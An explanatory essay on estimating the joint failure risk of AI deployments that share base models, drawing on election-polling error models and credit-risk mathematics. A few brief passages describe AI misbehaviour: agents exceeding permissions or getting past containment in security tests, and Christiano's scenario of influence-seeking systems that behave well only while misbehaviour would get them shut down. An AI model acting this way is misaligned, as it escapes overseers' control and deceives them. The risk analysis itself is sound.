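# Estimating the joint failure risk of AI deployments that share hidden causes

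## Joint failure risk and the independence assumption

Joint failure risk is the chance that several AI systems fail in the same period or on the same task. It has become a practical concern because many organisations now run AI systems that depend on a small number of base models, the large general-purpose models that a developer trains once and offers for many uses. A fault in one base model can affect every system that relies on it. Estimating joint failure risk requires knowing both how often each system fails and how the failures depend on each other. Engineers and election forecasters faced this problem of dependence long before AI developers did.

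A deployment is one AI system that one organisation uses for one purpose. A bank's customer chatbot and its fraud screen are two deployments, even if both call the same model. A deployment also includes more than its model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count the data, software, tools, memory and human oversight as parts of the system whose reliability is being assessed.

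Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions (which users, inputs and tools) and evidence gathered under those conditions. Their definition of failure includes unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an agent that completes its task by exceeding its permissions has failed. An organisation that changes the model, the prompt or a tool has a new configuration, and its old test results may no longer apply.

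Once failure is defined, a deployment's marginal failure probability, written p, is the chance that it fails in a stated period, ignoring all other deployments. Nearly all published failure rates are marginal. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that researchers traditionally study machine learning one model at a time. This habit has practical causes, since a developer tests its own model and a company that buys the model sees only its own logs. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a work on British operational resilience rules, points out that a fault in a widely used model reaches every firm that relies on it at once, yet no single firm can fully observe the correlation across the sector.

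Public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, do not provide joint failure rates. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) note in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) report success rates but not whether failures depend on each other. Anyone who wants a joint failure rate must therefore calculate it from the separate failure rates, usually by multiplying them, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

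### Two deployments with a 1% failure rate

Suppose a hospital uses one AI system to sort referrals and a bank uses another to screen payments, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, learning that one system has failed doesn't change the estimate for the other, and the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the systems instead share every cause of failure, both fail whenever either does, and the chance that both fail is 1 in 100.

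The two answers differ by a factor of a hundred, but both are compatible with the separate 1% rates. So is a joint probability of zero, which would mean the systems never fail in the same year. For two events with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both happen lies between max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) and min(p₁, p₂), limits known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Here, the range is 0 to 1%. Measuring each rate more precisely does not narrow it; that requires information about the two systems together.

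One common summary of that information is the failure correlation, r, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no failure records. It is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when they always coincide. For two deployments with the same p,

P(both fail) = p² + r · p(1 − p).

When p is small the first term is tiny, so even a weak correlation dominates the result. With p at 1% and r at 0.1, the chance of a double failure is 0.109%, about eleven times the independent figure. The full set of outcomes looks like this:

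| In one year | Never fail together | Independent | r = 0.1 | Share every cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fails | 98% | 98.01% | 98.109% | 99% |
| Exactly one fails | 2% | 1.98% | 1.782% | 0% |
| Both fail | 0% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The expected number of failures, in the bottom row, stays the same because it is the sum of the separate probabilities, however dependent the failures are. Dependence only moves probability from the middle row to the two extremes, making years with no failure slightly more common and years with a double failure much more common.

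A good track record can therefore be misleading. The chance of ten years without any failure is about 82% for the independent pair and about 90% for the pair that shares every cause. A failure-free decade is, if anything, mild evidence that a pair shares its causes, which is the more dangerous arrangement.

Tail risk is the chance of outcomes far worse than average, here a large number of failures at once. With two deployments, the tail is just the double failure. With a hundred, the average is one failure a year however dependent the failures are, but a year with dozens of failures is a realistic prospect only if they are dependent. The average error rate does not reflect this dependence, as Toups and colleagues illustrate with a hiring example. Three companies consider the same ten strong candidates, and each wrongly rejects two of them, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same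 two people, those two get no offers. If each company rejects different people, six candidates are rejected once each and everyone still has at least two offers.

The example is hypothetical, but experiments show that the independence assumption can fail badly. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 test missions in which one AI agent handed work to a second, and scored the results with fixed rules instead of another model's judgement. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. If the agents were independent and each failed half the time, that figure would be one in three, and it would be lower for more reliable agents. The measured failure correlation was 0.916. The failures were breaches of task rules in an experiment, not accidents in service, and the two agents worked on the same mission, unlike agents at a hospital and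 a bank, so the result does not give a value of r for real deployments. In this setting, however, multiplying the two failure rates would have badly underestimated the risk of joint failure, and a second copy of the model added much less protection than independence would imply.

### Common causes and contagion

Failures can coincide because of a common cause or contagion. A common cause is one condition that makes several deployments fail, such as a flaw in a base model they all use. For example, two agents that have never exchanged a message may invent the same figure because they run on the same model. In contagion, one system's failure causes another's, with no shared cause behind both, as when a research agent invents a figure and a second agent puts it into a contract.

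A correlation alone does not show whether failures spread from one system to another or came from a flaw the systems share, and the remedies differ. Cutting the links between systems stops contagion but does not fix a flaw that both already have. Using different models helps with the shared flaw, but an agent may still accept a bad input from a different model. In the handoff experiment, either cause was possible because the two agents shared a model and the second came after the first in the chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues partly separated the two causes by keeping the handoff and changing the second agent's model. The association between failures fell significantly, so at least some of it had come from the shared model.

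Official assessments treat the common cause as the larger worry for the economy as a whole. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss it under single points of failure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors. They observe that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one vulnerability can cause failures in several sectors at once. They add that repairs after release are difficult because they disrupt operations.

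They also claim that even models that seem independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems appear to process information in similar ways. If so, an organisation that buys from two suppliers could still have much less protection than it expects. Their evidence is indirect, a paper and a survey on similarities in how models represent data internally. Two models could have similar representations without making the same mistakes at the same time, so shared failures would need to be measured separately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also gives reason to expect some overlap, because developers train their models on much of the same data.

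In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues accept that agents on the same base model may fail together, but describe the empirical evidence from deployed systems as limited. The first edition (2025) had found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure. The experiments of 2026 have improved the evidence for test conditions, but the evidence from deployed systems is still roughly as limited as the second edition described.

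### Why simultaneous failures are worse

A hundred AI failures are easier to handle when they are scattered over a year than when they all happen on one morning. If they are scattered, staff can take over by hand, customers can go elsewhere, and engineers can deal with one problem before the next arrives. If they happen together, everyone needs the same engineers, and the alternative supplier may be down too. Toups and colleagues point out that a person misjudged by one model can seek a second opinion or change banks, but this doesn't help if every model misjudges them.

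The same holds for a whole society. Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Their examples of absorption include human operators who keep critical functions going and backup infrastructure that takes over from infected systems. These measures depend on something outside the failed system still working. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. Evidence from a storm may not carry over to software faults, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures would work against AI failures. We know from common experience that society can absorb scattered failures, but nobody has tested the plausible inference that it could not absorb a very large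 simultaneous one.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten, and the nine extra techniques do not reduce the risk. Real sets of safeguards fall between these extremes, and an estimate of catastrophic risk can change by many orders of magnitude depending on how correlated their failures are assumed to be. The paper concludes that a technique with a somewhat higher failure rate may deserve more research effort than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons from the rest.

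In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described how a joint failure could become permanent. In his scenario, training leaves some AI systems with a tendency to seek influence. They behave well while misbehaviour would get them shut down, and people correct the small failures that occur, so there are no medium-sized ones. Meanwhile, automation spreads until society could no longer recover if many systems failed together, and a war, natural disaster or cyberattack then triggers such a failure. His argument is based on incentives rather than measurement. If it is even partly right, however, the record before the catastrophe would contain only small, corrected failures, and a statistical model fitted to that record would have no data on large joint failures.

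### Three kinds of failure used as evidence

Much confusion about joint failure comes from treating different kinds of failure as the same. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as intended that results in incorrect outputs, harmful outputs or operational disruptions. These roughly correspond to the events that researchers and organisations record: wrong answers on benchmarks, harmful actions and service outages.

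Wrong benchmark answers are by far the most plentiful kind of failure data. Because many models take the same test, researchers can measure joint failure directly by counting the questions that two models both got wrong. But a wrong benchmark answer harms nobody, and the failure rate is per question, not per year. Converting it to a yearly rate requires an assumption about how much a deployment is used. A deployment that handles 1,000 tasks a year, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each, has about a 1% chance of failing at least once a year if its tasks fail independently. They may not, because tasks within a single deployment can also share hidden causes of failure.

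Service outages are the clearest case of joint failure in actual use, because an outage affects many of a provider's customers at once and has a date, a duration and usually an identifiable origin. They are still poor evidence about how models behave. An operator will normally notice an outage because the deployment stops answering, but a shared flaw in a model may produce confident wrong answers across many deployments without triggering an alarm. Two companies can also have strongly correlated outages because they use the same data centre, even though their models make unrelated mistakes.

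Harmful actions matter most for estimating catastrophic risk, but data on them are the scarcest. Pan and colleagues cite an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and security tests in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems. The first is a wrong answer that did damage because it was given in a live service, and the second is misconduct by an agent, so even this category mixes different kinds of failure. Reports of such incidents seldom include how many deployments were running, or for how many hours, so nobody can convert the counts into rates.

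The missing denominator matters in practice. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements from late 2017 to late 2019, in which four companies' self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. They used mileage records to compute disengagement rates, which ranked the companies differently than raw counts did. These rates cover only how often each company's cars disengage. Estimating a joint rate also requires knowing which deployments were exposed to the same model, update or attack at the time, and incident reports rarely record this.

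## How election forecasters modelled errors shared across states

The United States elects its president through separate contests in the states. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there, and 270 of the 538 votes win the presidency. A forecast therefore depends on both each candidate's chance in each state and how likely the polls are to be wrong in the same direction in several states at once. In 2016, forecasters using nearly the same polls gave Hillary Clinton between a 71% and a 99% chance of winning, mainly because they disagreed about how likely these shared errors were. The method for modelling shared polling errors can be applied to AI deployments, but the sizes of those errors can't, because polling errors are different from wrong benchmark answers and severe AI failures.

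### Three states that went the same way

On the morning of the 2016 election, the website FiveThirtyEight's polls-only forecast gave Donald Trump a 21.1% chance of winning Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. He won all three. If the results had been independent, the chance of that would have been 0.211 × 0.230 × 0.165, or 0.8%. The same three probabilities also allow a chance as high as 16.5%, which would apply if Trump were certain to win the other two states whenever he won Wisconsin, the least likely of the three.

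*Epic Fail?*, an article by Arnold Barnett of MIT in the magazine *Chance*, calculates a figure between these limits. In the 12 elections before 2016, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had backed the same candidate ten times. If x is the chance that Trump wins both, the chance that he wins exactly one is (0.230 − x) + (0.165 − x). Barnett set this equal to 2/12, the historical frequency of a split, and got x = 11.4%, three times the chance if the two states were independent. Michigan had voted with the other two all ten times they agreed, so the chance of winning all three was also about 11%.

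The estimate is rough because it relies on a dozen elections and uses how often the states voted alike as a stand-in for how often their polls went wrong together. It is still much closer to the upper limit than to 0.8%. FiveThirtyEight's model also treated the states as dependent, so 0.8% was not its forecast.

Dependence between states makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. On Barnett's figures, Trump was about 14 times as likely to win all three states as he would have been under independence. But his chance of winning at least one was only about one in three, compared with 49% under independence, because his wins tended to occur in the same scenarios. One win would have been enough, since he won 260 electoral votes outside these states.

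### A shared error of one point or four

Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist, gave Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. He explained his method two days before the vote in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016). He turned each state's polls into a probability and combined the contests as if they were independent. He then calculated that all the polls would have to move together by 2.6 points to produce a tie. Finally, he judged how likely a shared error of that size was, which depended on a single parameter.

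Wang modelled the shared error with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-like curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution. With a lead of 2.6 points, a typical shared error of 0.8 points gives Clinton a chance of about 98%. A typical error of 1.1 points gives 95%, and one of four points gives about 72%, almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's forecast. Changing only the typical size of the shared error therefore reproduces most of the disagreement between the two forecasts.

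Wang reached the same conclusion that December on the website of his forecasting project, the Princeton Election Consortium. His estimate of Clinton's lead had been very similar to FiveThirtyEight's, but he had put the shared error at under one point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. "The mistake was mine, in July," he wrote, explaining that the shared error had seemed a minor parameter when he set up the model. He had already put the actual shared error at 4% three days after the vote, in replies to readers under Wang (2016), *Politics & Polls #20*. His figure for FiveThirtyEight was an outsider's estimate, since the site had not released its code. The statistician Rafael Irizarry put the standard error of the shared part of FiveThirtyEight's forecast at about two points in Irizarry (2016), *Not all forecasters got it wrong*.

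Wang's evidence for his low figure was that the comparable error had been only about 0.6 points over the previous six presidential elections, and he could find no precedent for a five-point error against the leading candidate. Earlier in the campaign he had used a larger figure of three points, but set it to shrink as election day approached. This makes sense for errors caused by voters changing their minds, since they have less time to do so, but not for errors caused by flawed polling methods, which persist through election day.

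Drew Linzer, a political scientist whose final forecast gave Clinton an 88% chance, argued before the vote that polling errors were less correlated across states than people might expect. He relied on the 2012 election, when the polls had understated Barack Obama on average but overstated him in 22 states, and the errors in the 15 closest states had split eight to seven in direction. After the vote, in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), he reported that Trump's margin had beaten the polling averages by five points across all states, with nearly every error in the same direction. Clinton had led by two points in Florida and North Carolina, five in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and seven in Michigan, and she lost all five. The national polls were accurate by historical standards, according to AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report*, a review for the American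 association of pollsters, so a forecaster who checked only the national total would have missed most of the problem.

### Why more polls do not remove a shared error

Linzer's model used nearly 1,400 state polls. After the election, he reran it without the two firms that had supplied 29% of those polls, and the results hardly changed. A few bad pollsters could not explain the forecast's error, and more polls of the same kind would not have prevented it.

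To see why, write the error of poll i as the sum of two parts:

eᵢ = b + uᵢ

Here, b is the error that every poll of the race shares, and uᵢ is the error peculiar to one poll, such as the luck of its sample. Suppose that b has variance σ_b², that each uᵢ has variance σ_u², and that all of these errors are independent of each other. Averaging n polls leaves b as it was, because the average of n copies of b is b. The individual errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is σ_u²/n. So

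variance of the average = σ_b² + σ_u²/n.

As n grows, the second term approaches zero but the first does not change. The shared variance is a floor. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of two points and the individual errors have one of three:

| Number of polls averaged | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average's error | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation if all error were independent | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

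The two rows start at the same value, so a forecaster cannot tell them apart from the accuracy of single polls. With 100 polls, someone who assumes independence will claim more than five times the precision the average has. In this example, the errors of any two polls have a correlation of 4/13, or about 0.31, so averaging any number of polls gives no more precision than averaging 13/4, or 3.25, independent ones.

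### How large shared polling errors have been

Measuring polls' bias and variance separately requires many races, each with several polls and a known result. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) uses 4,221 polls of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. It includes only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, so that few voters would have changed their minds between poll and vote. A typical poll missed by 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins of error implied.

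That alone would not show a shared error, because independent polls can also be noisier than pollsters report. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues therefore simulated polls with no shared error but twice the sampling variance. The real polls' averages were still much more scattered than the simulated polls' averages, especially in races for senator and governor.

They then fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates the effects of groups and of the units within them together. The units were polls and the groups were elections. Each election had its own error shared across its polls, which could drift as the vote approached, and its own extra variance beyond ordinary sampling variance. The model also assumed that the shared errors of all the elections came from the same distribution. When an election had only two or three polls, the model therefore also used data from other elections, which moved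 that election's estimate towards the overall average. This is called partial pooling. As a check, they fitted the model to simulated polls with no shared error, and it estimated the error at about 0.2 points, close to the correct value of zero.

| | Senator | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 1,646 | 1,079 | 1,496 |
| Typical error of one poll (points) | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Typical error from sampling alone (points) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
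| Results inside the usual 95% interval | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Average size of the shared error (points) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

These figures are in points of a candidate's share of the two-party vote. One point of share changes the margin between two candidates by two points, so the shared errors correspond to about 4.2, 4.6 and 2.4 points of margin, the unit that Wang and Linzer used. Part of each error is specific to one state and would average out across the country, so the national part is smaller than these totals.

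Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls share errors because different firms fail to reach the same kinds of people, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and correct for non-response (people who do not answer the survey) in similar ways. When a state held two elections in the same year, correlations between the two races' shared errors ranged from 0.39 to 0.50. Polls' errors were about as large a month before the vote as a week before, which counts against Wang's decision to let his shared error shrink.

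These estimates of shared error may be somewhat too high. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2022) concluded that earlier estimates were too high by about 10% in presidential races and 25% in Senate races. Its model let voters' preferences follow an irregular path instead of a straight line, so that a late change of opinion would not count as a polling error. Cutting the Senate estimate by 25% would still leave more than a point and a half of shared error, which averaging polls would not remove.

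From 1998 to 2014, the errors centred on zero, so the polls did not favour either party in the long run. The average size of the shared error also showed no consistent trend, even though survey response rates fell from 36% to 9% between 1998 and 2012. The next shared error will therefore probably be of a similar size to past ones, but forecasters have no reason to expect it to help one party more than the other. Irizarry stated the day after the 2016 vote that forecasters cannot use data from one election to determine its shared error in advance, but can learn from past elections how much such errors vary.

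### Simulating national and regional errors

FiveThirtyEight's forecasters used simulation to model errors shared across states, according to *Digging into election models* (2020), an outsider's reading of the site's published method. They first average the polls in each state, giving more weight to better and more recent ones and correcting for each polling firm's usual lean. They then draw a random national error and spread it over the states so that states with similar populations or locations tend to receive similar errors. This gives one possible set of results, from which they count electoral votes. They repeat the simulation thousands of times, and a candidate's chance of winning is the share of runs they win.

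Starting from Clinton's actual leads in the final 2016 polls, one such run might draw a national error of four points against her and a further two points in the industrial states around the Great Lakes. Her five-point leads in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin become one-point deficits. In Florida, outside the region, the national error alone turns a two-point lead into a two-point deficit. She keeps Michigan by one point, unless the state's own error removes that lead. In another run, the national error may favour her and she loses none of the four. The forecaster doesn't have to specify the chance that she loses all four, because it follows from the sizes of the errors.

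Deciding which states should share errors is harder. A forecast method that Good Morning America published uses three measures of similarity between states. The forecasters fitted a regression (an equation that predicts one quantity from others) to turn these measures into a correlation for each pair of states, and used the correlations for both movements in the polls and polling errors. The correlation for a given pair can differ widely between models. FlowingData's *comparing correlation in the fivethirtyeight and economist election forecasts* (2020) reports that Hawaii had a correlation of about 0.7 with Washington and Oregon in FiveThirtyEight's model that year but 0.2 in *The Economist*'s, probably because only FiveThirtyEight grouped states by region. FiveThirtyEight's correlations were negative for some pairs, and critics disputed its most extreme simulations, for example in *Reverse-engineering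 the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020).

### A correlation matrix for the states

*The Economist*'s forecasters started from an earlier model. Linzer's *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (2013) had combined historical forecasts with state polls in one model, which could update its estimates of opinion in every state as new polls came out. During the 2016 campaign, a forecaster who posts as pakremp (2016) added polling errors with a correlation of 0.7 between states. But the modelled errors were too small for the correlation to protect the forecast much. Their standard deviation was only about one point of vote share, which implied a 95% probability that the polls in a close state were within two points. Linzer had reported an average miss of five points of margin, or about two and a half points of share.

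In *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) describe the model they built for *The Economist*. It first predicts each state's election-day result from past results, the economy and the president's approval rating. It then models opinion in each state as a random walk (a path of small random steps) linking that prediction to the current day. The steps are correlated across states, so a new poll in Wisconsin also changes the estimate for Michigan.

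The journal version, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election*, contains an equation for state polls of this form:

logit(θ) = μ + α + ζ + ξ

Here, θ is the share of respondents the model expects to back the Democrat, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the share between 0 and 100%. The term μ is true opinion in that state on that day, α corrects for the polling firm and its methods, and ζ is extra noise in that one poll. The last term, ξ, is the error that all polls of the state share. The code Morris presented in a lecture, *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting* (2020), assigns the same value of ξ to every poll of a state.

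Before the election, forecasters cannot separate μ from ξ using state polls alone. If every Michigan poll overstates the Democrat's support by three points, the results look the same as if the polls were accurate and that support were three points higher. Including the shared term ξ therefore does little to correct the estimate and mainly widens the uncertainty around it. Because the values of ξ are correlated across states, the forecast widens for many states together.

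Heidemanns and colleagues built the correlation matrix, a table with one correlation for each pair of states, from past election results and other state characteristics, such as education. They set the negative correlations to zero, then added a constant to every entry so that even very different states would tend to move together. They used a scaled copy of the matrix for the polling errors.

A negative correlation between two states would mean that when the polls overstate a candidate's support in one, they probably understate it in the other. The two errors would partly cancel in the national result, and the forecast would look safer than it should. Setting negative correlations to zero removes this effect. Adding a constant c to every entry in the matrix is equivalent to adding the same random error to every state, with variance c and independent of the other errors. The constant in *The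 Economist*'s matrix therefore serves the same purpose as FiveThirtyEight's national error.

For example, suppose two similar states start with a correlation of 0.8 and two dissimilar ones with −0.3. The second step leaves the 0.8 unchanged and raises the −0.3 to 0. Adding 0.5 makes the values 1.3 and 0.5, and raises each state's variance from 1 to 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 turns the values back into correlations of about 0.87 and 0.33. The dissimilar states' errors, which tended to partly cancel at the start, now tend to go in the same direction.

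These steps involve a good deal of judgement. Heidemanns and colleagues chose the details of the matrix so that it gave reasonable national and state swings, and they warn that the forecast is sensitive to how they built it. The matrix also describes how states vote, so using it for polling errors assumes that polls fail in similar ways in states with similar voters. This assumption is plausible, but the voting data cannot confirm it.

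When applied to 2016, the model still overestimated Clinton in Michigan and other Midwestern states, but its forecast was less certain than one based on a simple polling average would have been. With the polls available, the shared term could do no more than reduce that certainty.

The shape of the error curve also matters, but the data provide very little evidence about it. According to *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, a normal distribution puts about 0.1% of outcomes more than three units above its centre, while a t distribution with four degrees of freedom puts 2% there. Almost all past elections lie near the middle, where the two curves look similar.

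### The elections after 2016

By 2020, forecasters had reason to expect shared errors, and that year's polling error was larger than the one in 2016. Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* analysis that found polls overstated Democrats by 4.7 points in 2020, compared with a miss of three points in 2016. The polls nevertheless looked less bad in early results. Among states that had nearly finished counting three days after the vote, *Presidential Polling Error* (Wang, 2020) counted only two where the polls had pointed to the wrong winner. The number of wrong calls is a poor measure of shared error because it depends on both the size of the error and how close the races are.

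In 2024, the polls again understated Trump, by 2.9 points in the *Post*'s analysis. In *2024 presidential election model methodology update*, Silver describes his model as the one he ran at FiveThirtyEight in 2020, with few exceptions. *The Comovement of Voter Preferences* (Chernov, Elenev and Song, 2025) shows how much the correlations between states can matter. Its model combined polls with prices from betting markets on individual states, and on October 25 it gave Trump an 84.2% chance of winning. Setting the correlations to zero, while keeping each state's probability the same, raised his chance to 96.8%.

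Trump won, so the forecast without correlations would have scored better. This is only weak evidence in its favour, because both forecasts made him the clear favourite and one election cannot show whether 84% or 97% was right. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a central difficulty in the field, since presidential elections are too rare to show whether forecasters' probabilities are accurate. Polling errors provide a better test because their size can be measured in every race with polls.

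The polls understated Democrats in the midterm elections of November 2026, though many people had expected them to understate Republicans again. The *Atlantic* article quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) describes Democratic voters who remembered 2016 and 2024 and were braced for disappointment. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their final polling averages by an average of 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of about 2.8 points since 1998. They did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, and the average miss was almost the same in Senate, governor and House races.

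Polls of different races in the same state also had similar errors. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, calculated errors of 9.5 points in the Texas Senate race and 9.4 in the Texas governor's race. In Georgia, the errors were 9.4 and 8.3. These figures are weak evidence about the typical race because they come from incomplete counts and he selected the largest misses. But the two errors within each state were close, as one would expect from the correlations that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found between different offices.

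The size of the 2026 polling miss depends on which contests are counted. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026), published by the news site Axios the day after the vote, compared the Democrats' lead of roughly 13 points in the national House vote with the 8.9-point lead in a single polling average. Morris combined the national House vote with individual Senate, House and governor's races with at least 95% of votes counted, and ranked the 2026 miss only fourth, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. For the national House vote alone, he found a miss of about five points, even larger than Rothschild's. The two accounts are compatible because the national House polls did worse than the polls of individual races. Morris's broader count is more useful for estimating shared error across many contests.

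The cause of the error seems to have changed along with its direction. Morris attributes the misses of 2016 and 2020 to non-response, but he blames most of the 2026 miss on turnout models, the rules pollsters use to decide which respondents will vote. He tested this with his own surveys, weighted so that all adults matched Trump's narrow win in 2024. Respondents who said they would definitely vote had favoured Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, almost the same margin as among people who actually voted in 2026. They favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the expected final result of 14. The surveys had apparently reached the right people, and the errors came from choosing among them afterwards. The turnout models that relied most on whether people had voted in the past did worst.

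His evidence does not completely rule out non-response. He points out that Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats may have been less likely to answer, and that a comparison of past votes would not detect this. But the share of Trump voters who switched was slightly higher in his poll than in the survey of actual voters, so there is no sign that such people were missing.

Rothschild raises another possibility, that pollsters' corrections for earlier misses may have contributed to the new one. Nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 adjusted their samples for party or past vote, and the *Post* had warned in October that polls built around the 2024 electorate could understate Democrats if many Trump voters stayed home. Morris's analysis points more to turnout models than to the adjustment itself. Still, a correction that most of an industry adopts can itself become a common cause of error,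 especially when conditions change in a way that makes it wrong everywhere.

Past polling errors were a better guide to the size of the 2026 error than to its direction. Moving the averages three points towards Republicans, to allow for another miss like 2016, would have raised the average error from 3.5 points to 6.5. A forecaster who allowed for an error of the same size as past ones, in either direction, would have found 2026 unremarkable. But estimating that size requires a long record. The *Post* found shared errors of less than one point in both 2018 and 2022, so an estimate based on those two midterms alone would have been too low, as Wang's was.

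## How a shared cause changes the chance of many failures

An election forecaster can get every state's probability right and still misjudge the chance that many states vote the same way. Similarly, an analyst may know how often each AI deployment fails, and even how strongly each pair's failures are correlated, without knowing how likely a year with dozens of failures is. The example below uses invented numbers, so it is not evidence about benchmark errors or severe failures. The mathematics applies to both, because the failure probability p can be per question or per year.

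### One hundred deployments and a common shock

Suppose 100 deployments each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is one. If the failures are independent, the number of failures N follows the binomial distribution:

P(N = k) = C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k deployments out of 100. The terms from k = 10 onwards sum to 0.000000076, so the chance of ten or more failures in a year is about 1 in 13 million.

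Now add a common shock, an event that makes every deployment in the group fail at once. It might be a faulty update to a base model that all 100 use. Let its probability π be 0.1% a year. To keep p at 1%, the chance of failing in a year without a shock has to fall slightly. Call that chance a. Then

p = π + (1 − π)a,

which gives a = 0.009/0.999, or about 0.90%.

The chance of ten or more failures is now just over 0.1%, about 13,000 times what it would be if the deployments failed independently. Nearly all of that chance comes from the shock.

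The failure correlation r follows from the chance that two given deployments both fail. Either the shock occurs, or it doesn't and both fail separately:

P(both fail) = π + (1 − π)a² = 0.00108

r = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = (0.00108 − 0.0001) / 0.0099 = 0.099

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same model for wrong answers by language models. Substituting for a simplifies the correlation to

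r = π(1 − p) / (p(1 − π)).

When both probabilities are small, this is close to π/p, the share of a deployment's failure probability that comes from common shocks. This share, the common-cause fraction, is 10% here. Engineers call it the beta factor and estimate it from equipment records.

As with the hospital and the bank, a correlation of about 0.1 makes two deployments about eleven times as likely to both fail as they would be if their failures were independent. This applies to each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 deployments.

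### A shared condition that varies by degree

A shock either happens or doesn't. Other shared conditions vary by degree, such as how far users' requests have drifted from the data on which developers tested a model. The standard model for this case comes from banking. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, gives each borrower a variable that combines a shared part and a private part:

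Xᵢ = √ρ · Y + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

Y is the same for everyone, and each Zᵢ belongs to one borrower. All are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots ensure that each Xᵢ also has standard deviation 1 and that any two have correlation ρ, the latent correlation. Borrower i defaults if Xᵢ falls below a threshold c, chosen so that each borrower defaults with probability p. For p = 1%, c is −2.33.

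This is the one-factor Gaussian model. Like each poll's error in the polling model, Xᵢ is the sum of a shared part and a private part. A threshold then turns Xᵢ into a yes-or-no outcome. For loans, Xᵢ represents the value of the borrower's assets, which can be estimated. Nobody can observe the equivalent for an AI deployment, so there Xᵢ is only a mathematical device. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) applies the same equations to language models that answer true-or-false questions.

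Once Y takes a value y, the remaining randomness is private, so the failures are independent. Each happens with probability

p(y) = Φ((c − √ρ · y) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. In a very large pool, the private parts cancel out, as they did when forecasters averaged many polls. The share of deployments that fail is then simply p(y), and the shared condition alone determines how bad the year is. It follows that

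P(share that fails ≥ x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ).

A fair comparison of this model with the common shock requires the ρ that produces the same r. The chance that two deployments both fail is the chance that two normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below c. Setting this chance to 0.108% and solving numerically gives ρ = 0.454.

The latent correlation is much larger than the failure correlation because rare failures reflect only a little of what the underlying variables have in common. The two are easy to confuse. Using r = 0.099 in the model in place of ρ would make ten or more failures among the 100 deployments look about 20 times less likely than they are. An earlier version of Chen's analysis of language models contained this error.

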